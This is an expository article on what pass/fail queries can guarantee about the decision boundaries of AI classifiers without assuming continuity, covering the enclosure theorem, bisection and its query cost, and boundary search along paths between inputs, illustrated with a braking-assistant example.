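# Guarantees about pass/fail boundaries of AI classifiers without assuming continuity

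## What a pass/fail boundary is and what can be guaranteed about it

A pass/fail classifier gives every input one of two labels. A spam filter is one example. Another is an AI system combined with the test that judges its behaviour, because running the system on an input and grading the result produces a pass or a fail. The classifier divides the inputs into two sets, and the boundary is where they meet. Engineers, software testers and people who explain machine-learning models all have reasons to locate it. Often they can only do this by trying inputs one at a time, and each trial requires a simulation or a physical test. A small body of theory deals with what such trials can prove about the boundary without assuming that the classifier behaves smoothly.

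Consider a driving assistant that should brake for an obstacle in the lane. Each test sends the car towards the obstacle at a speed between 0 and 64 km/h (about 40 mph), and the run is a pass if the car stops in time. For now only speed varies, so an input is a point on a line. Adding fog density later as a second variable would make each input a point in a plane.

American regulators have written a similar test into law. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued in May 2024, requires a car to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 miles per hour, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. To pass, a car must make no contact in any of the listed tests, according to BodyShop Business' *NHTSA Issues Finalized Rule on Automatic Emergency Braking*. In November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving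 the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031, citing tests in which current systems struggled at high speed and in low light, as CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports.

### The basic terms

The function f(x) equals 1 when the assistant passes at speed x and 0 when it fails. A query is one run of the classifier on a chosen input, and the tester sees only the label. The label may come from a numerical score. For the assistant, a natural score is the spare distance, which is the distance to the obstacle when the brakes engage minus the distance the car needs to stop. The label is pass when the score reaches a threshold, here zero.

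The boundary is the set of inputs that have both passing and failing inputs arbitrarily close to them. Suppose the assistant passes at every speed up to and including 41.3 km/h and fails at every speed above. The boundary is then the single point 41.3, which is a passing input. If the assistant also passed between 44 and 47 km/h, the boundary would be the three points 41.3, 44 and 47.

The ε-neighbourhood is the set of all inputs within distance ε of the boundary, where ε is the error the user accepts. If the boundary is the single point 41.3 km/h and ε is 0.5 km/h, the ε-neighbourhood runs from 40.8 to 41.8 km/h. A bracket consists of a passing input, a failing input and a path between them. Its width is the distance between the two inputs, so a pass at 40 km/h and a fail at 44 km/h form a bracket 4 km/h wide.

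Research on neural networks often uses a different definition of the boundary. *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Karimi, Derr and Tang, 2019) defines it as the set of inputs for which two classes have equal scores. This mostly agrees with the definition by neighbours when the score is smooth, but not when it jumps. Suppose that above 41.3 km/h the assistant switches to a slower braking routine, and the spare distance jumps from 0.8 m to −2 m. The car stops in time at 41.3 km/h and hits the obstacle at 41.4, but no speed has a spare distance of exactly zero, so the definition by scores yields no boundary. It can also yield a boundary where there is none. If the spare distance falls to zero at 30 km/h and then rises again, the definition by scores puts a boundary at 30, even though every neighbouring speed passes. The definition by neighbours gets both cases right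 and needs only labels.

### Why nobody can assume continuity

A function is continuous, roughly, if a small enough change in the input changes the output by as little as one likes. A car's stopping distance is continuous in speed, and going 0.01 km/h faster adds only a few millimetres to it. By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function that is positive at one end of an interval and negative at the other is zero somewhere between. There must also be a boundary between a pass at 40 and a fail at 44, but its existence does not depend on this theorem.

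But the theorem assumes continuity. The label takes only the values 1 and 0, so it is continuous along the line of speeds only if it never changes, in which case there is no boundary to find. Any path from the set of passes to the set of fails still contains a boundary point, and the proof does not require the classifier to be continuous.

It is reasonable to assume a continuous score behind the label for a braking distance calculated from physics, but usually not for AI behaviour. Language models process text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and there is no halfway point between one token and another. Ordinary software can have the same kind of gap. *Understanding on the Edge* (Akbarova, Dobslaw and Feldt, 2026), a study of how to explain test boundaries to software professionals, uses the example of an e-mail checker that accepts an address beginning "a.b" and rejects one beginning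 "a..b". There is no address halfway between the two. Many AI systems also draw their outputs at random, so the same prompt can lead to a good answer on one run and a bad answer on the next. And the tester may never see a score, because the vendor keeps it internal or because the verdict comes from a human judge who records only pass or fail.

Still, it is easy to assume continuity without noticing. *Analysis of Generalizability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) correctly states that a line between two inputs of different classes must cross the decision boundary. It then describes the crossing as an input with a score of about 0.5, but such an input need not exist if the score jumps. The binary search of Karimi and colleagues stops once the two class scores differ by less than a small amount, for instance 0.0001. On the assistant that switches braking routines, a search with this kind of stopping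 rule would keep halving the interval and never stop. Neither problem affects the results on neural networks, whose scores normally vary continuously with the input, but both matter when the methods are applied to a whole AI system and its test.

### Presence guarantees and absence guarantees

A presence guarantee is a proof that some boundary point lies within a stated distance or stretch. The pass at 40 and the fail at 44 prove that at least one boundary point lies between 40 and 44. An absence guarantee is a proof that no boundary point lies in a stated region. If the region is in one piece, all of it has the same label, and a single query inside it shows which label it is. Only an absence guarantee can support the claim that the assistant stops at every speed from 0 to 40 km/h.

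Two queries are enough to show that a boundary exists, if one passes and the other fails, but no finite number can show that a continuous range of speeds has no boundary unless the tester knows something more about the classifier. For example, a classifier that passes at all 65 whole-number speeds from 0 to 64 km/h could still fail between 30.2 and 30.4 km/h. The bracket from 40 to 44 km/h establishes one boundary point but leaves open how many others exist.

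An engineer choosing the top speed at which drivers may switch on the assistant needs a guarantee of absence, meaning that no speed up to that limit produces a failure. The American standard has the same form because "up to 62 miles per hour" covers every speed in the range, while any test programme consists of finitely many runs. For repairing the assistant, a guarantee of presence is more useful. It provides a pass and a fail very close together, and comparing the two runs can show what changed.

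Safety work tends to mix presence claims with absence claims. ISO/PAS 21448, a standard for autonomous and assisted driving, calls for engineers to identify unsafe situations and demonstrate that they are sufficiently implausible. To help with this, *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) introduces DeepJanus, a program that uses evolutionary search to find pairs of similar inputs, one of which the system handles well and the other badly. In tests on the lane-keeping component of a simulated self-driving car, the pairs for a well-trained system consisted almost entirely of unrealistic roads that violate civil engineering practice, while the pairs for a poorly trained one included many valid roads. Each pair is solid evidence for a presence claim. However, a system passes Riccio and Tonella's quality check if its entire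 pass/fail boundary lies outside the realistic inputs, which amounts to the absence claim that no realistic road makes the car fail. A search that finds no such road supports this claim but doesn't prove it.

Explanations of single decisions involve the same split. A driver asks why the car hit the obstacle at 44 km/h and is told that it would have stopped at 40. This is a counterfactual explanation, and according to *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), an ideal one changes the input values as little as possible. The run at 40 proves that a change of 4 km/h is enough. Calling this the smallest possible change adds an absence claim, that no speed between 40 and 44 passes, which is false with the boundary at 41.3.

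Estimates of the distance to the boundary have the same limitation. One method in *Smoothing the Black-Box* (2026) labels a set of points around an input and uses the distance to the nearest one with a different label as the estimate. If the straight line to that point stays within the permitted inputs, the boundary is at most that far away, but it may be much nearer.

Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, express the difference in logic. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features whose current values guarantee the prediction for every input that shares them. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can be changed to produce a different prediction for at least one input. In their example, a classifier with three yes/no features outputs 1 if x₃ holds or if x₁ and x₂ both hold. The input (1, 0, 0) gets a 0. Keeping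 x₂ and x₃ at 0 guarantees this output whatever the value of x₁, so the guarantee covers a region of two inputs. Changing only x₂ gives (1, 1, 0), which gets a 1, and this single input is enough to make x₂ a contrastive explanation.

Ignatiev and colleagues also define a mixed kind of explanation: a change to the features that guarantees the new prediction throughout a region, not just at the witness. They can compute it for tree ensembles and neural networks because they reason over the model's inner structure, which a tester who can only query the model cannot do.

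### Where the question arose

Chemical engineers have worked on absence guarantees since the 1980s. Tian, Jagana and colleagues (2024), in *Feasibility/Flexibility-based optimization for process design and operations*, trace the field to papers by Halemane and Grossmann in 1983 and Swaney and Grossmann in 1985. A plant has a design d, uncertain conditions θ and controls z that its operators can adjust, and it must satisfy a list of constraints gⱼ(d, z, θ) ≤ 0. The feasibility function is

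ψ(d, θ) = min over z of max over j of gⱼ(d, z, θ),

the worst constraint value that remains after the best possible adjustment. A negative ψ means that the plant can operate, a positive ψ that it cannot, and ψ = 0 marks the boundary. With its sign reversed, ψ is a score. For the driving assistant, d would be the brakes and software, θ the fog and z the braking force.

The flexibility test takes the maximum of ψ over a range of conditions. If that maximum is negative, the plant can operate throughout the range. The flexibility index is the largest factor by which one can scale a box of conditions around the normal ones without including any condition under which the plant fails. Drug makers have a commercial reason to want such results, because they can change process settings within an approved "design space" without new regulatory approval.

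These methods need equations. When the equations are missing or too slow to evaluate, engineers sample instead. Boukouvala, Muzzio and Ierapetritou (2012), in *Feasibility analysis of black-box processes using an adaptive sampling kriging-based method*, fitted an interpolating surface to the feasibility function and chose further samples adaptively to limit how many they needed. In a tablet-making application that Tian and colleagues describe, new samples refine the fitted surface near the boundary until a set number of samples has been used. This stopping rule doesn't bound how far the estimated boundary is from the true one.

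Software testers focus on boundaries because faults cluster there. In boundary value analysis, a tester uses the specification to divide the inputs into groups that the program should treat alike, then tests on both sides of each edge. *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis* (Dobslaw, de Oliveira Neto and Feldt, 2020) adopts a description of boundaries as pairs of inputs that are close together and belong to adjacent groups. This suits text and other discrete inputs, where "arbitrarily close" has no useful meaning. The paper also separates the expected boundary, which comes from the specification, from the actual boundary in the running program. The two differed in the date library of the programming language Julia. The library accepted the day after its supposed latest date, and when given the 31st of December in a later year, it returned the 28th without an error. The assistant's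 makers would be in the same position if they specified stops at up to 50 km/h and the actual boundary was 41.3 km/h.

In *Epsilon-Neighborhood Decision-Boundary Governed Estimation (EDGE) of 2D Black Box Classifier Functions*, Goutham, DalferroNucci and colleagues at Ohio State University and Ford (2025) observed that existing adaptive sampling methods do not guarantee closeness to the boundary. To address this, their EDGE algorithm narrows a bracket to width ε and then follows the boundary through a two-dimensional space, using only labels. They assume that "a continuous boundary exists". This is a condition on the shape of the boundary, so a classifier that jumps from pass to fail can meet it.

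### The conditions behind the guarantees

So far each speed has had one fixed label. But on a wet road the assistant might stop at 41 km/h in nine runs out of ten. The speed then has a pass rate, p(41) = 0.9, and the tester has to choose a target rate τ, often one half, that separates acceptable from unacceptable inputs. Goutham and colleagues recognise that repeated queries can give different results and suggest making ε large enough to cover the variation, but this requires already knowing how wide the uncertain stretch of speeds is.

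The examples have also had thin boundaries, a few points on a line or a curve in a plane, but the definition allows a boundary to fill the whole space. If the assistant passed at every speed that can be written as a fraction of whole numbers and failed at all others, every speed would be a boundary point, and a proof that some boundary point lies within ε of 41 would be correct but useless.

Finally, a pass/fail boundary requires agreement on what counts as a pass. People will rarely disagree about whether a car stopped short of an obstacle, but they may well disagree about whether it braked "comfortably". For a test like the second, the label depends on the verdict protocol, which consists of the rubric, the judge, the model version, the settings and the number of runs. Changing the judge can move the boundary even if the car stays the same.

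## Why a pass and a fail enclose a boundary point, and how bisection narrows it

A theorem about sets guarantees that there is a boundary point between a pass and a fail. On a line, it has a short proof by repeated halving, and the search for the boundary follows the same steps. Testers often cite the intermediate value theorem instead, but that theorem requires a continuous function, and a label that changes is not continuous.

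### Why the intermediate value theorem does not apply to labels

The University of Pennsylvania's *Section 5.1 connected sets* gives the general form of the intermediate value theorem, in which a continuous function on an interval takes every value between its values at the two ends. The best-known case is where that value is zero. The entry *intermediate value theorem* in the online mathematics encyclopedia nLab cites an early rigorous proof by Bernard Bolzano from 1817.

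The driving assistant's label is always 1 or 0, because every run ends in a pass or a fail. It is 1 at 0 km/h and 0 at 64 km/h, so if it were continuous, the intermediate value theorem would require it to equal one half at some speed in between. No such speed exists, so the theorem shows only that this label, like any pass/fail label that takes both values, is not continuous.

Goutham and colleagues nevertheless base their EDGE algorithm on the theorem "applied in the boolean context", meaning to a function whose only values are 0 and 1. They conclude correctly that the segment between a pass and a fail contains a boundary point, but this doesn't follow from the theorem they cite. Readers may infer from the citation that the method needs a continuous classifier, and so rule it out for AI systems on which it would work.

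### The enclosure theorem

A set is connected if it is in one piece, meaning it cannot be divided into two non-empty parts such that every point has some space around it free of points from the other part.

If a connected set C contains at least one point of a set A and at least one point outside A, then C contains a boundary point of A. This result may be called the enclosure theorem. For a tester, A is the set of passing inputs and C is the stretch of inputs between a pass and a fail. The result is standard, and Cohen sets it as an exercise in *Topology IV*. Meunier's *Note sur la connexité*, a text for French students preparing for competitive entrance examinations, calls it the customs-crossing lemma, because a traveller on foot cannot get from one country into another without crossing the border.

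A page of worked textbook solutions, *Munkres Introduction to Topology*, gives a proof by contradiction. If C contained no boundary point, every passing input in C would have some space around it without fails, because otherwise fails would lie arbitrarily close to it and it would be a boundary point. Likewise, every failing input in C would have some space around it without passes. The passes and fails would then divide C into two parts of the kind that a connected set cannot have.

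This proof assumes something about C, namely that it is in one piece, and nothing at all about how the classifier assigns its labels.

Meunier asks students to derive the intermediate value theorem from the lemma. Let f be a function that is negative at one end of an interval and positive at the other, and let A be the set of inputs where f(x) is zero or more. By the enclosure theorem, the interval contains a boundary point c of A, so arbitrarily close to c there are inputs where f is zero or more and inputs where f is negative. If f is continuous, f(c) must therefore be zero. Only this last step requires continuity, so a tester who wants only a boundary point doesn't need to assume it.

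### Bisection as a proof

Suppose that after a software update the assistant stops the car in time at every speed up to and including 40.3 km/h, and the car hits the obstacle at every higher speed. The tester knows only that a run at 64 km/h ended in a collision and that the car passes the test at 0 km/h because it doesn't move. Starting with the interval from 0 to 64 km/h, the tester repeatedly tests the midpoint and keeps the half with a pass at one end and a fail at the other.

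| Query (km/h) | Label | Bracket afterwards (km/h) | Width (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | pass | 32 to 64 | 32 |
| 48 | fail | 32 to 48 | 16 |
| 40 | pass | 40 to 48 | 8 |
| 44 | fail | 40 to 44 | 4 |
| 42 | fail | 40 to 42 | 2 |
| 41 | fail | 40 to 41 | 1 |

The midpoint either passes or fails, so its label differs from the label at exactly one end of the bracket. Bisection can therefore always keep the half between the midpoint and that end.

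Repeated halving proves the enclosure theorem on a segment for any classifier. If the halving never stops, each bracket lies inside the one before and is half as wide, so the brackets close in on a single speed c that lies in all of them. For any positive distance r, the bracket eventually becomes narrower than r, and from then on both its ends are within r of c. One end passes and the other fails, so there are passes and fails arbitrarily close to c, which is the definition of a boundary point.

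Since c lies in every bracket, the tester can stop after six queries knowing that c is between 40 and 41 km/h. Both ends of this bracket are within 1 km/h of a boundary point, and the midpoint, 40.5, is within 0.5 km/h of one. The proof requires every label to be correct. If the assistant had failed at 32 km/h by chance, the search would have continued below 32, where there is no boundary point.

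Goutham and colleagues use the same search inside EDGE, but they continue until the bracket's width is strictly less than ε. With ε at 1 km/h, they would make a seventh query at 40.5 km/h and finish with a bracket from 40 to 40.5 km/h.

### The cost, and why no method does better

Halving a bracket of width W n times shrinks it to W/2ⁿ, so reaching width ε takes log₂(W/ε) queries, rounded up. For the 64 km/h range, a bracket of 1 km/h takes 6 queries, 0.1 km/h takes 10, and 0.01 km/h takes 13. Driving at every whole-number speed between 0 and 64 would take 63 runs to find the limit to within the same 1 km/h that bisection reaches in 6.

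A counting argument shows that 6 queries is the minimum. Suppose the tester knows that the assistant has a single limit somewhere between 0 and 64 km/h, and uses a method that makes at most k queries. Each query returns one of two labels, so there are at most 2ᵏ sequences of labels, and each sequence leads to one final bracket. Together these brackets must cover the whole range, because otherwise the limit could lie outside all of them. If no bracket is wider than ε, they cover at most 2ᵏ × ε. Hence 2ᵏ × ε ≥ 64, so k ≥ log₂(64/ε). For brackets of 1 km/h, this gives k ≥ 6, since five queries could produce at most 32 brackets, which would cover only half the range.

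The bound holds even for methods that use earlier labels to choose the next query, because the argument counts every possible sequence of labels. No method can be faster for irregular classifiers in general, because it would also have to work on classifiers with a single limit, and the bound applies to those.

A tester who correctly guesses that the limit is just above 40 km/h can confirm it with two queries, at 40 and 41, but a wrong guess pushes the total above six. Running simulations in parallel can also save time. Three simultaneous runs at 16, 32 and 48 km/h cut the bracket to a quarter of its width, so three such rounds narrow it as much as six rounds of bisection, but they use nine queries instead of six.

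The formula counts passes and fails equally, but on a test track a fail is a collision, and four of the six queries above are collisions. If only one more collision is allowed, the tester has to start at 1 km/h and climb in steps of 1 km/h, which may take 63 runs. If two are allowed, 11 runs are enough. The tester drives at 11, 21, 30, 38, 45 km/h and so on, making each step 1 km/h smaller than the last, until the first collision. The tester then returns to the last speed that passed and climbs from there by 1 km/h at a time.

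The bisection count also leaves out the queries needed to find the first pass and the first fail. In a braking test, a high enough speed will produce a fail. But if a system fails on one input in a thousand, random sampling needs about a thousand queries on average to find the first failure, far more than the halving needs afterwards.

### When the score jumps

Suppose the label depends on a score s(x), such as the assistant's spare distance, and is pass when s(x) is zero or more. Bisection converges to a speed c, and speeds arbitrarily close to c include some with negative scores and some with non-negative scores. If s is continuous at c, then s(c) = 0 and the search has found an input at the threshold. Otherwise, the score jumps across the threshold at c.

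The size of the jump in s at c limits how far s(c) can be from the threshold, zero. The oscillation of s at c measures this jump. It is the gap between the highest and lowest values of s near c, in the limit as the neighborhood shrinks to c, and it is zero where s is continuous. If the oscillation is at most δ, the values of s close enough to c fit into a range only negligibly wider than δ. That range includes s(c) and scores on both sides of zero, so s(c) is within δ of zero.

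How useful this bound is depends on δ. If an instrument rounds a smoothly varying spare distance to the nearest 0.1 m, the recorded score moves in steps of 0.1 m, and bisection leads to a speed where that score is within 0.1 m of zero. If instead the assistant switches to a slower braking routine above 40.3 km/h and the spare distance drops from 0.8 m to −2 m, δ is 2.8 m. The bound is still correct, since the score of 0.8 m at 40.3 km/h is within 2.8 m of zero, but it gives the engineer very little information.

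Labels contain no information about δ, so the tester has to learn it from somewhere else. Even a visible score isn't enough, because spare distances of 0.8 m at 40.30 km/h and −2 m at 40.31 km/h could come from either a jump or a very steep continuous fall.

A score can be guaranteed to have an exact zero without being continuous. By Darboux's theorem, another exercise in Meunier's note, a derivative takes every value between any two of its values, even if it is not continuous. A score that is the derivative of some function would therefore equal zero somewhere in the bracket. But a tester who sees only labels can check neither that the score is continuous nor that it is a derivative.

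Bisecting by exact score raises a further difficulty, because each step requires deciding whether the score at the midpoint is below zero. If a computer can only calculate the score to more and more decimal places, a run of zeros never settles whether a later digit will make it negative. This is one way to see why the usual intermediate value theorem is not valid in constructive mathematics, where a proof that something exists has to provide a way of computing it. nLab gives a weaker, constructive version, in which for any tolerance, however small, there is an input whose score is within that tolerance of zero. The proof, which nLab credits to Frank (2020), halves the interval as usual when the midpoint score is clearly positive or clearly negative. When the score is too close to zero to tell, the proof moves to an interval of the same halved width that overlaps both halves. A pass/fail classifier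 needs none of this, because the test result already shows which side of the threshold the run is on.

### Chains of inputs

A computer stores only finitely many numbers, so it runs a finite version of the argument. If the assistant receives its speed in tenths of a km/h, there are 641 possible inputs from 0.0 to 64.0. None of them is a boundary point under the definition that uses "arbitrarily close", because the nearest other input is always 0.1 km/h away. The enclosure theorem doesn't apply either, because 641 separate points are not a connected set.

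In any finite chain of inputs that begins with a pass and ends with a fail, some two neighbours have different labels, because the input just before the first fail is a pass. This holds without any notion of distance, so it applies to a chain of texts in which each is one edit away from the next. The same reasoning appears in the sorites paradox, in which someone removes a heap of sand grain by grain.

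Bisection works on positions in the chain, not on distances. The 641 speeds make 640 steps, and 10 queries narrow these to one step, with a pass at 40.3 and a fail at 40.4. These two speeds are neighbours in the chain, so no narrower bracket exists. Dobslaw and colleagues use the same kind of neighbouring pair as a boundary in software.

Ordinary computer arithmetic fits this description exactly. Most programs store non-whole numbers in a standard floating-point format. *A Practical Approach to Interval Refinement for math.h/cmath Functions* (Bagnara, Chiari and colleagues, 2016) defines an order on these numbers in which each one except the last has a next one. In the common double-precision format, neighbouring numbers around 40 are about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ apart, so 53 halvings narrow the range from 0 to 64 to two neighbours there.

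The real-number version of bisection can loop forever on the system that works in tenths of a km/h. If the tester sets ε to 0.05, the bracket from 40.3 to 40.4 is still too wide, but its midpoint, 40.35, rounds to one of the two ends. The query then returns a label the tester already has, and the bracket doesn't shrink. The search should therefore also stop when the two ends are neighbouring values.

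### How many boundary points a bracket contains

Suppose the assistant also fails between 20 and 24 km/h, where it switches from a short-range camera to a long-range radar, loses track of the obstacle and hits it. It still stops at all other speeds up to 40.3 km/h.

The six queries at 32, 48, 40, 44, 42 and 41 km/h return the same labels as before. After the pass at 32, the tester never tests a speed below 32. The final bracket, from 40 to 41, is still correct, but a tester who reads it as "the assistant stops at every speed up to 40" is wrong.

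Bisection can never turn up evidence against a single limit, however many limits there are. Every query lies between the fastest pass and the slowest fail so far, so either label is consistent with a single limit. To find evidence of more than one, the tester has to query outside the current bracket.

A bracket does show whether the number of label changes between its ends is odd or even, provided that number is finite. Each change flips the label, so ends with different labels have an odd number of changes between them, and ends with equal labels have an even number, which may be zero. From 0 to 64 km/h the assistant now has three changes, at 20, 24 and 40.3.

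The same count explains why bisection always keeps a change. The tester queries the midpoint and keeps the half whose ends have different labels. That half has an odd number of changes, so it has at least one, while the discarded half has an even number. After the query at 32, the discarded half contained two changes and the remaining half one. Once the bracket is narrower than the smallest gap between boundary points, it contains exactly one change.

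The change that the search finds depends on where it starts. If the first collision had been at 44 km/h instead of 64, the first midpoint would have been 22, a fail, and the search would have closed in on 20 km/h. Two testers who started from these different speeds would report limits of about 40 and 20 km/h for the same assistant, and both would have valid brackets.

A single boundary point can involve two label changes. Suppose the assistant passes between 20 and 24 km/h but fails at exactly 30. This adds one boundary point, at 30, but two changes, from pass to fail and back. The bracket from 0 to 64 then contains three changes and two boundary points. Only the number of changes has to be odd. If there are infinitely many changes, their number is neither odd nor even, but the halving proof still holds because it doesn't rely on counting them.

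Extra changes also occur in programs whose formula has only one threshold. Bagnara and colleagues studied the mathematical functions that come with the programming languages C and C++. The hyperbolic tangent, for example, always rises, but its computed version can occasionally drop before rising again. They call these drops glitches, and most are one unit in the last stored digit deep and two such units wide. If a classifier compares the computed value with a threshold that falls inside a glitch, the labels of successive inputs can run fail, pass, fail, pass, although the formula changes only once from fail to pass. The effect is too small to notice in a car's speed, but a proof that the formula has a single threshold doesn't automatically apply to the running program.

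### When every speed is a boundary point

The enclosure theorem holds for every classifier, but it is useless for some. Suppose an assistant passes at every rational speed (one that can be written as a fraction of whole numbers) and fails at all others. Then every speed is a boundary point, because between any two speeds there are others of both kinds.

Suppose bisection on this assistant starts with a pass at 0 km/h and a fail at 45√2 km/h (about 63.64), which is irrational. The midpoint between a rational and an irrational number is always irrational, so every query fails. The passing end never moves, and the search closes in on 0. If it started with a pass at 40 km/h instead, it would close in on 40. Both results are correct, because 0 and 40 are both boundary points, but which one the search finds depends entirely on the tester's starting point.

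On a computer, the assistant would pass every test anyone could run, because every finite floating-point number is a fraction of whole numbers.

No real assistant behaves like this, but a finite version of the example is easier to imagine. Suppose speed is measured in tenths of a km/h and the assistant passes when the last digit is even. Starting from a pass at 0.0 and a fail at 63.9, bisection finds a neighbouring pass and fail in 9 queries. It doesn't reveal that the other 638 neighbouring pairs also contain a pass and a fail. An engineer couldn't learn what happens at the assistant's limit by comparing the two runs, because no single speed separates the passes from the fails.

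So the guarantee is useful to the extent that labels near the bracket agree with the end they are closest to. A tester can check this with a few more runs. After narrowing the bracket to 40–41 km/h, testing speeds such as 38, 39, 42 and 43 would expose an assistant that changes its behaviour every tenth of a km/h, unless the chosen speeds happened to line up with the pattern. Irregular speeds such as 38.7 and 39.2 make that less likely. If every label agrees with its nearest end, that is evidence of a clean limit, but not proof.

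### Staying inside the domain

The theorem also requires the set of inputs between the pass and the fail to be connected, meaning in one piece. Suppose drivers can use the assistant only from 0 to 30 km/h in town and from 50 to 64 km/h on main roads, and it passes throughout the first range and fails throughout the second. A pass at 20 and a fail at 55 then enclose no boundary point, because every permitted speed has the same label as the permitted speeds near it. Bisection would first call for a test at 37.5 km/h, where the assistant doesn't operate. According to the University of Pennsylvania page, the connected subsets of a line are exactly the intervals, so a single gap there is enough to invalidate the argument.

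With two or more variables, a path between a pass and a fail can often go around the forbidden inputs. Suppose fog density is a second variable alongside speed, and the rules permit speeds above 30 km/h only while fog density is below 50 per cent. The assistant passes at 40 km/h in clear air and fails at 25 km/h in 90 per cent fog. The straight line between these inputs leaves the permitted region, because the speed is still nearly 32 km/h when fog density reaches 50 per cent. But the tester can keep every input within the rules by first lowering the speed from 40 to 25 km/h in clear air and then raising the fog density from 0 to 90 per cent.

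An examination exercise, Cahier de Prépa's *RMS 2022 [531]*, states the version of the theorem that covers such cases. If a continuous path starts at a point in a set A and ends at a point outside A, then some point on the path is a boundary point of A. Only the path has to be continuous, and the tester chooses the path but doesn't control the classifier.

The enclosure theorem also applies to connected sets in which no path joins the pass to the fail, though permitted regions in practical testing are rarely like this. Meunier's example is the graph of sin(1/x) for x above zero, which oscillates faster and faster as x approaches zero, together with the vertical segment it approaches. This set is connected, but no path within it leads from the segment to the curve. If the segment contained a pass and the curve a fail, the set would contain a boundary point, but there would be no path between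 the two along which to bisect.

To bisect along a path, the tester numbers its points from 0 at the pass to 1 at the fail, in proportion to the distance travelled, and repeatedly halves that range. Narrowing the boundary to a stretch of length ε takes log₂(L/ε) queries, rounded up, where L is the length of the path, measured on a common scale that the tester has chosen for speed and fog. A detour that doubles the length adds one query.

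## Drawing a path between two images, texts or scenarios

To bisect between two images, sentences or traffic scenes, the tester has to choose a path of inputs from the one that passes to the one that fails. Such inputs have no natural order like that of speeds, where the values between 40 and 44 km/h are already defined. Any boundary point that bisection finds therefore depends on the chosen path.

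Suppose the assistant brakes for a cyclist on the left of the lane in daylight, but not for a cyclist on the right of the lane at dusk. A tester with a simulator can move the cyclist across the lane in daylight and then turn down the light. Every image along this path shows one whole cyclist. If a search along the path ends with a pass at 24 per cent of full daylight and a fail at 23, the tester knows roughly how dark it has to get before the assistant fails to brake for a cyclist in that position.

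The tester could also blend the two images. For a number α between 0 and 1, each pixel's brightness is (1 − α) × (its value in the first image) + α × (its value in the second). At α = 0.5, the blend shows two half-transparent cyclists. Using bisection, the tester might find that the assistant brakes at α = 0.31 and not at 0.32. That bracket is as valid as the first one, but it applies to blended images that no car will encounter on the road.

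The tester also has to choose a distance. A common choice for images is Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in brightness at each pixel. In a 28 by 28 pixel image with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), turning one black pixel white gives a distance of 1, and lightening every pixel by 0.04 gives a distance of 1.12. If the image shows the digit 1 as a white vertical stroke, 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide, shifting the stroke sideways by one pixel changes 40 pixels and gives a distance of about 6.3, although the image still shows a 1.

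Replacing Euclidean distance with another standard pixel distance, such as the largest change at any one pixel, doesn't move the boundary, because images that are arbitrarily close by one measure are also arbitrarily close by the other. But changing the distance can change which of two brackets is narrower and which failing image is nearest.

### Bisection on straight blends

Sin and Toutounchian (2025), in *Towards Personalized Treatment Plan*, search along straight lines between records to find counterfactual explanations, for example for a model's prediction that a patient has heart disease. Their method, SSBA, pairs each correctly classified record with a record from the other class and bisects the segment between them to find a point on the decision boundary. After doing this for thousands of pairs, it picks the boundary point nearest to the patient.

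In the proof, the records of one class are red, those of the other are blue, and an edge joins every red record to every blue one. Bisection shortens each edge while keeping one end red and the other blue, as it does with a bracket of speeds. If the ends start a distance d apart, ⌊log₂(d/ε)⌋ + 1 steps bring them less than ε apart (⌊ ⌋ means rounding down), so the midpoint of the final edge is within ε of both a red point and a blue point.

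The proof assumes a trained model with two labels and at least one correctly classified record of each class. Like bisection on speeds, it needs labels that don't vary from run to run, but it doesn't need continuity. Sin and Toutounchian define a boundary point as one within ε of *correctly classified* points from both classes. But the midpoints are invented patients with no true diagnosis, so nobody can say whether the model classified them correctly. This slip is easy to repair, because the proof works if "class" means the model's prediction.

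The published algorithm also uses a different stopping rule from the proof. It stops when the interval for α, which is a fraction of the path, is shorter than ε. With the usual ε of 0.001, this takes ten halvings whatever the length of the path, so two records that start 200 units apart end up about 0.2 apart, nearly 200 times the stated ε.

Blending also causes problems for categories such as sex, which SSBA codes as whole numbers but allows to be fractional during the search. Sin and Toutounchian prove that each feature of a boundary point stays between its lowest and highest values in the data, which rules out a patient aged 150. But a value within that range can still be impossible, such as the 1.5 pedestrians halfway between a traffic scene with one pedestrian and a scene with two.

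SSBA therefore usually discards boundary points whose categories differ from the patient's. If none are left, it changes only the continuous features, each by at most 20 per cent, and returns the permitted point closest to the boundary. This point may have the same label as the patient, and the guarantee then no longer holds because it requires one pass and one fail. Sin and Toutounchian report that SSBA beats two established programs, DiCE and Alibi, under such restrictions. However, they measure success as the distance to the nearest boundary point that SSBA found, which is the quantity SSBA minimises.

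Label-only attacks, which test the robustness of image classifiers, also use bisection to find how far an image can move in a given direction before its label changes. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) observe in *ADBA* that locating boundaries exactly takes many queries, which limits how often these attacks succeed.

### Paths through more realistic inputs

A generative model can supply more realistic images for the middle of a path. It turns a list of numbers, called coordinates, into an image. If it was trained on handwritten digits, most lists produce something that looks like a digit. The tester blends two lists instead of two images and generates an image from each blend. With the usual kind of neural network, the image changes continuously as the blend does, as long as any random noise the generator adds stays fixed. Equal steps in the coordinates may not change the image equally, so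 the tester should measure the width of the final bracket on the images.

*Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea in a tool called Mimicry, which uses StyleGAN, an image generator whose coordinates are grouped into layers. In one version, the first three layers control overall shape, the next four control texture and finer structure, and the last ones mostly affect colour. Mimicry blends each layer by its own weight, so it can give a 5 some of the shape of a 6 while keeping the 5's texture. An evolutionary search adjusts the weights until the classifier is about equally confident in the two classes.

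Even these images often show nothing recognisable. Weißl and colleagues asked about 20 people per dataset to name every class they could see in a sample of the images. For handwritten digits, people recognised some class 96.5 per cent of the time on average. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs of many kinds of object, they did so 71.1 per cent of the time, and they saw one of the two classes that Mimicry had blended only about a quarter of the time. Although the sample had only ten images per method and dataset, the drop is large.

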